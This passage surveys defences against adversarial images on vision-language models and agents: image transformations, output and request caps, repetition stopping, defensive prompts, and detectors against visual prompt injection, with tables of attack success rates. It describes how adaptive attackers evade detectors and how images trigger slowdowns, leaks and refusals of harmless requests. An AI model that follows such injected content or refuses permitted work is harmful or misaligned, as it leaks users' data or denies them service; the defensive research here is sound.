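An optimised image depends on precise pixel values, so a small disturbance may stop the attack from working. JPEG compression discards fine detail, blur averages neighbouring pixels, and quantisation rounds each colour value to one of a few levels.

*ChronoPatch* tested four image transformations as defences on Qwen3-VL: compression, blur, quantisation, and random resizing with padding. Answers to attacked images were 110.68% longer than answers to clean ones without a defence, and 45.48 to 67.88% longer with one. The transformations removed 39 to 59% of the extra tokens but shortened the whole answer by only about 20 to 31%. They also cut the increase in running time from 142.42% to between 49.65 and 74.57%. The 142.42% figure comes from the main experiment, where answers were 132.53% longer, so the time and length figures may not describe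 the same images.

Ni and colleagues compared ten defences on five models. Their percentages show how much each defence reduced the total cost of an attacked request, averaged over length, energy and time. Eight of the ten were:

| Defence | JPPO | Verbose Images | LingoLoop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light JPEG compression | 1.5% | 10.8% | 12.6% |
| Resizing and restoring | 8.7% | 9.8% | 15.3% |
| Quantisation to 32 levels | −2.2% | 6.4% | 8.8% |
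| Quantisation to 16 levels | 7.4% | 8.9% | 16.8% |
| Gaussian blur | 1.5% | 15.6% | 24.5% |
| Median filter | 7.2% | 13.5% | 18.9% |
| Cleaning up the question | 5.8% | 11.1% | 20.7% |
| Stopping on repetition | 3.7% | 10.8% | 5.7% |

The other two were stronger JPEG settings, which reduced JPPO's computing load by 6.8% and 8.6%. The defences weakened JPPO the least on average, probably because part of the attack is in the question, which image processing doesn't change. On Qwen2.5-VL, the nine defences other than early stopping reduced JPPO's computing load by an average of 2.8%. A reduction of that size would bring a 5.8-fold increase in energy use down to about 5.6-fold.

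Small differences in the table may mean little. For example, one defence removes odd symbols and repeated phrases from the question. This should hardly affect LingoLoop, which uses a short standard question, yet the computing cost it caused fell by 20.7%.

How much a defence affects ordinary users depends on what they upload. Compression changed the average length of Qwen3-VL's answers to clean images by only 1.6%, but length doesn't show whether the model can still read small print on a receipt. Resizing also creates a risk, as Trail of Bits showed when it used resizing to reveal hidden instructions.

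Neither team let the attacker adapt to the defence. Adapting would be easy for the attacker in *ChronoPatch*, who needs only the length of the answer and could run the same search with the transformation in place. An attacker who uses gradients can approximate them for steps such as rounding, and can average over random steps. Gu and colleagues cite a test of this on a system in which a small device sends difficult images to a larger model in the cloud. The attack tries to make the device send every image. Adapted attacks defeated all twelve transformations tested, restoring the share of images sent to the cloud to at least 99.8%.

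Robust training, another defence, exposes a model to attacked inputs while it learns. Gu and colleagues describe two examples of its use against slowdown attacks. One raised the speed of an attacked object detector from 13 to 43 frames per second. The other protected a text classifier that can stop early on easy inputs, but reduced its accuracy on normal text by about 8 to 18 percentage points. Neither model is a VLM, so it remains unclear whether a robustly trained image encoder would shorten a VLM's answers to sponge images.

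### Penalising or stopping repetition

A repetition penalty lowers the score of every token the model has already used. At a setting of 1.2, the software typically divides a positive score by 1.2, so a repeated token with a score of 12 drops to 10 and ranks below a new token with a score of 11.

*ChronoPatch* tested a repetition penalty on 100 pairs of clean and attacked images for each of two models. The penalty shortened answers to attacked images by 45.40% on Qwen3-VL and 66.27% on InternVL3. It also changed 94 of the 100 clean answers on Qwen3-VL and 51 on InternVL3, because ordinary sentences repeat words too. The changed answers weren't necessarily worse, and the average length of clean answers changed by only −3.91% on Qwen3-VL and +7.00% on InternVL3. But a penalty could seriously damage tables, code or exact transcriptions, where the correct output is repetitive.

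Early stopping ends an answer once it becomes too repetitive, without changing the scores. The version in *ChronoPatch* checked the last 128 tokens and stopped the answer when the share of repeated four-token sequences reached 30%. It cut off 29 attacked answers on Qwen3-VL and 26 on InternVL3, reducing the average length by 26.77% and 36.02% respectively.

The InternVL3 figure doesn't fit the paper's main results, where attacked answers averaged 1,022 tokens with a cap of 1,024. If the answers in this trial were equally long, cutting 26 of the 100 to zero tokens would reduce the average by only about 26%. Either the attacked answers in this trial were much shorter, or one of the figures is wrong.

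Repetition checks can't stop an attack that produces long but varied text. Ni and colleagues tested a rule that tracked the share of repeated words and looked for phrases of up to four words that occurred three times in a row. It shortened the answers produced under the JPPO attack by only 2.55%, because they rarely loop.

The same rule reduced LingoLoop's computing cost by only 5.7%, which is harder to explain, because an answer that repeats itself until it reaches the cap should trigger the rule early. Perhaps the random sampling in this test broke up the loops.

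An adaptive attacker could also aim for varied text from the start, as Verbose Images does. That attack still reached the output cap when Fu and colleagues banned repeated pairs of tokens. A check of only the displayed words would also miss Hidden Tail, whose extra tokens never appear on screen.

### Choosing an output cap

An output cap doesn't have to recognise an attack, which is an important advantage over detectors, since attackers can learn to evade them. Gu and colleagues cite an attack on reasoning models that got past three kinds of detector at least 98.4% of the time.

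An instruction to be brief is a weaker defence. In tests without an attacker, telling models to reason concisely shortened their answers by about 48% with little loss of accuracy outside mathematics. Another method adjusted a model's weights and cut its average reasoning from 741 to 225 tokens. Gu and colleagues point out that neither method guarantees a maximum length. An adversarial image might still make the model continue.

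A cap does harm to the people who need long answers. Suppose a service gives 100,000 ordinary answers a day, with an average of 300 tokens, or 30 million tokens in total. The operator uses its records to count how many answers each cap would cut off, and then works out how many tokens 1,000 sponge images could produce if they all reached the cap:

| Output cap | Ordinary answers cut off | Tokens from 1,000 sponge images | Share of normal daily output |
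|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 12,000 | 0.5 million | 1.7% |
| 1,024 | 4,000 | 1.0 million | 3.4% |
| 2,048 | 1,000 | 2.0 million | 6.8% |
| 8,192 | 50 | 8.2 million | 27% |

Lowering the output cap from 8,192 to 2,048 tokens avoids up to 6.1 million tokens generated under attack and cuts off 950 more ordinary answers. Lowering it to 1,024 avoids only another million tokens but cuts off 3,000 more answers. A cap of 2,048 looks like a reasonable choice because ordinary answers are cut off every day, even when there is no attack.

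A cap that cuts off 1% of answers overall can still be a serious problem for one group of users. Suppose 2,000 of the daily requests ask for a transcription of a scanned document, and 800 of the 1,000 answers over 2,048 tokens are transcriptions. The cap would then cut off 40% of transcriptions. The operator could instead cap captions at 512 tokens and transcriptions at 8,192. An attacker who uses the service directly could get the higher cap by asking for a transcription, but a third party who plants an image can't choose the question.

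A "continue" button would reduce the harm further, because people who need more text could ask for it, and those who see the same word repeated would probably stop. The output cap also has to count hidden reasoning and special tokens, because generating them takes time too.

### Capping what enters a stage or what leaves it

A limit saves computation only if it applies before the expensive work. Gu and colleagues call a limit on the items entering a stage an "admission cap" and a limit on the stage's results an "emission cap".

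Object detectors compare candidate boxes to remove duplicates. In one test, four attacks left 152 to 300 boxes after this step, and lowering the maximum number of results to 10 reduced the count to between 6 and 8. But the software applied this limit after comparing all the candidates, so it did not reduce the work of comparing them. A limit applied before the comparison would have restricted how many candidates the software had to compare.

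TrackShield, a defence for software that follows objects from one video frame to the next, uses entry caps. Under the SlowTrack attack, the caps alone cut tracking time from 139.90 to 12.62 milliseconds per frame. Adding steps to remove likely false objects cut it to 6.27 milliseconds, and the share of frames that missed a 50-millisecond deadline fell from 100% to 0.7%. On ordinary video, a cautious setting lowered the tracking accuracy score by 0.97 points, while the most aggressive setting lowered it from 57.19 to 14.70. The attacker did not adapt to the defence. In another tracker, the caps barely helped because most of the delay came from an earlier step.

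Limiting the length of a VLM's answer also limits the computation used to generate it, provided the software stops the model as soon as it reaches the limit, because each token takes one decoding step. If a service lets the model generate 8,000 tokens but shows the user only the first 500, it still has to compute all 8,000. An output limit also doesn't reduce the computation needed to process the input, which requires a separate limit, such as one on image size or the number of visual tokens.

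### Limits on a shared server

Even with an output cap, one user can send many expensive requests. Ni and colleagues tested a limit on their four-card server, where a few attacked requests a minute were enough to cause an overload. Each account could send two requests at once and five a minute after that. The table shows the 95th-percentile response time for ordinary users, compared with the time without an attack, on MS-COCO photos:

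| Protection | Qwen2.5-VL | BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.9 times | 108.6 times |
| Request limit | 13.1 times | 80.7 times |
| Request limit and text safety filter | 14.5 times | 86.4 times |
| Request limit and stopping on repetition | 12.4 times | 72.5 times |

The limit of five requests a minute helped, but ordinary users still waited far too long. The attacker averaged only two to four requests a minute, so the server rejected only those that came in bursts. The text filter, which looks for harmful requests, did more harm than good here. It rejected 1.2% of JPPO questions on Qwen2.5-VL and 0.3% on BLIP-2, and made clean requests take 21 to 24% longer.

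Limiting the number of requests works poorly against an attack that makes each request use more computing time. On Qwen2.5-VL, five attack requests a minute would take 120 seconds of computing time, half of what the four cards can provide in a minute. If the operator instead gave each account 23 seconds of computing time a minute, a user could still send five ordinary requests, but an attacker could send only about one. The server would have to deduct the time after each answer, since the answer's length isn't known in advance.

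The simulated ordinary users sent at most one request a minute each, so the limit rarely affected them. A real user who uploaded ten receipts in quick succession would have the third one rejected. The attacker used a single account and did not try to evade the limit, but someone with ten accounts would have ten times the budget. A planted image would use up the budgets of the people who opened it, so they could lose access to the service as well.

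An overall limit on traffic from untrusted accounts stops an attacker with many accounts, but it also blocks some honest newcomers. Gu and colleagues cite a test on the system that sends difficult images to the cloud. During a flood of requests from fake accounts, the limit reduced the 99th-percentile response time for ordinary users from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds. But the system rejected 52.1% of legitimate requests from users who had not signed in, up from 2.8%.

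Caching helps if the attacker sends the same input repeatedly. Ni and colleagues calculated that the server would avoid overload if it reused an earlier answer for 35 to 50% of attacked requests on Qwen2.5-VL, or 65 to 85% on BLIP-2. If the cache requires an exact match, an attacker could defeat it by changing one pixel.

Timeouts free the machine only if the server stops generating when the time runs out. If the app just stops waiting, the model keeps writing an answer nobody will read, and the user may send the request again. Scheduling can also protect ordinary users by keeping requests that need a lot of computation apart from short ones. Gu and colleagues describe PD3F, a defence for text models that combines scheduling by expected computation with early stopping. Its developers report up to 500% more capacity for users during an attack, but they did not test it against an adaptive attacker.

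### Preventing disclosure

Output caps do little against leaks because secrets are short. A 16-digit account number takes about 16 tokens even at one token per digit, well under a cap of 256. A tighter cap might stop the model from copying a whole document at once, but an attacker who can ask repeatedly could collect the text in pieces.

The safest measure is to keep secrets out of the model's context. If a shop's chatbot needs only a customer's payment status, ordinary software can look it up and send the chatbot "paid" or "unpaid" without the card number. Instructing the model to keep a secret is a much weaker defence, as Chen and colleagues' models had such an instruction and still disclosed 82 to 100% of the facts the attackers wanted.

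When a model does need private data, developers can tell it to treat text in images as information, not as instructions. Cui and colleagues tested neutral prompts that did this. Across all nine models and five types of task, the prompts reduced the average attack success rate only from 55.20% to 50.60%, and the rate rose in five of the 45 combinations of model and task type.

Their safety prompt, which told the model to refuse malicious or illegal activity and to give this rule priority over later instructions, worked much better. The average attack success rate fell to 19.54%, with reductions in all 45 combinations. On document tasks, which included attempts to extract personal details, it fell from 49% to 14%. But one model, GLM-4.6V, still clicked the forged element in 47% of desktop tasks.

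It is unclear how the safety prompt affects ordinary work. Without an attack, agents completed an average of 84% of tasks, but Cui and colleagues report this figure alongside the neutral prompts, not as a test of the safety prompt. A cautious agent might also refuse real security alerts. The forged messages were fixed in advance, so the attackers could not adapt them to either prompt.

Defensive prompts did far worse when the attack looked routine. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used pop-ups with ordinary requests, such as one to sign in again. The button led to an attacker's page whose address did not appear in the screenshot. An attack counted as successful if the agent downloaded a file, granted a permission or typed anything into a fake sign-in form. Only typing into the form could disclose a password,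 and the test passwords were not real.

The adaptive attacker used a language model to rewrite the pop-up and change its appearance, with up to ten attempts per page and feedback from the defence. The agents used Qwen3-VL-8B, and one type could also read a list of the page's buttons and fields. The table gives success rates for half of the defences tested:

| Defence | Screenshots only: fixed | Screenshots only: adaptive | With page elements: fixed | With page elements: adaptive |
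|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | – | 89.3% | – |
| Warning in the prompt (from VPI-Bench) | 96.5% | 99.1% | 89.4% | 96.7% |
| Examples of safe behaviour in the prompt | 36.9% | 69.8% | 90.9% | 95.2% |
| WARD-2B, a trained detector | 91.5% | 96.1% | 87.0% | 92.0% |
| SnapGuard, a screenshot detector | 24.3% | 78.3% | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| DeAction, a check on each action | 60.9% | 88.3% | 70.4% | 74.1% |

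Nearly all of SnapGuard's alarms came from a measure of the screenshot's visual complexity, which an attacker could change without changing the pop-up's request. Its apparent success in blocking most attacks shows why trials with fixed attacks can mislead. DeAction worked better on agents that read page elements, but it also raised alarms in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages, compared with five of 60 for agents that used only screenshots.

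Zhang and colleagues also retrained WARD-2B on their attack pages. The attack's success rate fell to zero, but the detector then flagged 38.9% of legitimate pop-ups for one type of agent and 76.7% for the other, up from 1.1%. These false alarms are unsurprising because the real difference between legitimate and malicious pop-ups was where the button led. The baseline success rates of 91.5% and 87.0% look like those of undefended agents and match the fixed attack, which suggests that no attacker adapted to the retrained detector.

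Developers can enforce limits with software outside the model that checks a link's real address, lets the agent send email only to known contacts, or blocks web requests to unfamiliar sites. An adversarial image may still cause the model to attempt a forbidden action, but the software will block it. These limits also block some legitimate requests, such as an email to a new customer, and they leave open the channels the agent needs for its work. In GhostCommit, for example, the secret leaked through code that the developer published, so blocking outgoing web requests would not have stopped it.

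Users who are asked to confirm an action can catch what the rules miss, such as the email that sent out calendar data in Trail of Bits' demonstration. People who see dozens of confirmation prompts a day may approve them without reading, so it makes sense to ask only before data leaves the account or before an action that is hard to undo. Cui and colleagues list confirmation and outside permission checks as defences that still need testing on their benchmark.

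Text filters offer little help against adversarial images. Jica and colleagues note that the filters commonly used against injected instructions check only the text, not the pixels of an accompanying image.

### Recovering from forced refusals

The obvious response to a suspicious refusal is to alter the image slightly and ask again. *Answer It or Not?* (Bai, Ren and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest test of this defence. Its method, ProAda, uses the same mechanism as a forced refusal to help people protect their own photos, making a VLM answer "Unknown" to private questions while still answering harmless ones.

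They built images for BLIP-2 with a budget of 16/255, using 200 photos, and then applied five transformations:

| Transformation | Private questions answered "Unknown" | Harmless questions with nearly the same answer as before |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 92.4% |
| Rotation | 62.0% | 79.6% |
| Blur | 81.8% | 79.4% |
| Fewer colour levels | 81.4% | 80.0% |
| Random noise | 80.1% | 79.2% |
| Brightness | 81.8% | 79.1% |

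Of the transformations tested, rotation worked best, but the model still answered "Unknown" to most private questions. Bai and colleagues report that after every transformation, all the replies to private questions differed from those for the clean photo, though some may have differed only in wording. The transformations also changed more of the answers to harmless questions, so retrying with a transformed image can replace a refusal with a wrong answer. An attacker who expected rotation could include rotated copies in the search for an adversarial image.

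Sending the same image to a different model looks more promising. InstructBLIP answered "Unknown" to only 9.6% of private questions when given ProAda images built on BLIP-2. The operator would run the second model only after a refusal, which would add little computation. An attacker could counter this by optimising the image on both models at once, as Shao and colleagues did.

*PDA* (2026) describes a defence that rewords a question in several ways, breaks each version into smaller questions and combines the answers. In its published examples, the defence corrects wrong answers but not refusals. VMA's images would probably fail against it on InternVL-2.5, where they rarely worked on reworded questions. Attention Hijacking nearly always worked on reworded questions, so the combined answer would usually be the attacker's. Asking five versions takes about five times as much computing, and a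 sponge image could prolong all five answers.

Before retrying a request, the operator has to decide which refusals are suspicious. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests 17 open models for refusals of harmless requests that occur only when the user attaches an image, even a blank one. A refusal that appears only with an image is therefore weak evidence of an attack. Automatic retries also give people with harmful requests another chance to get an answer, so the operator should check that the request is harmless before retrying.
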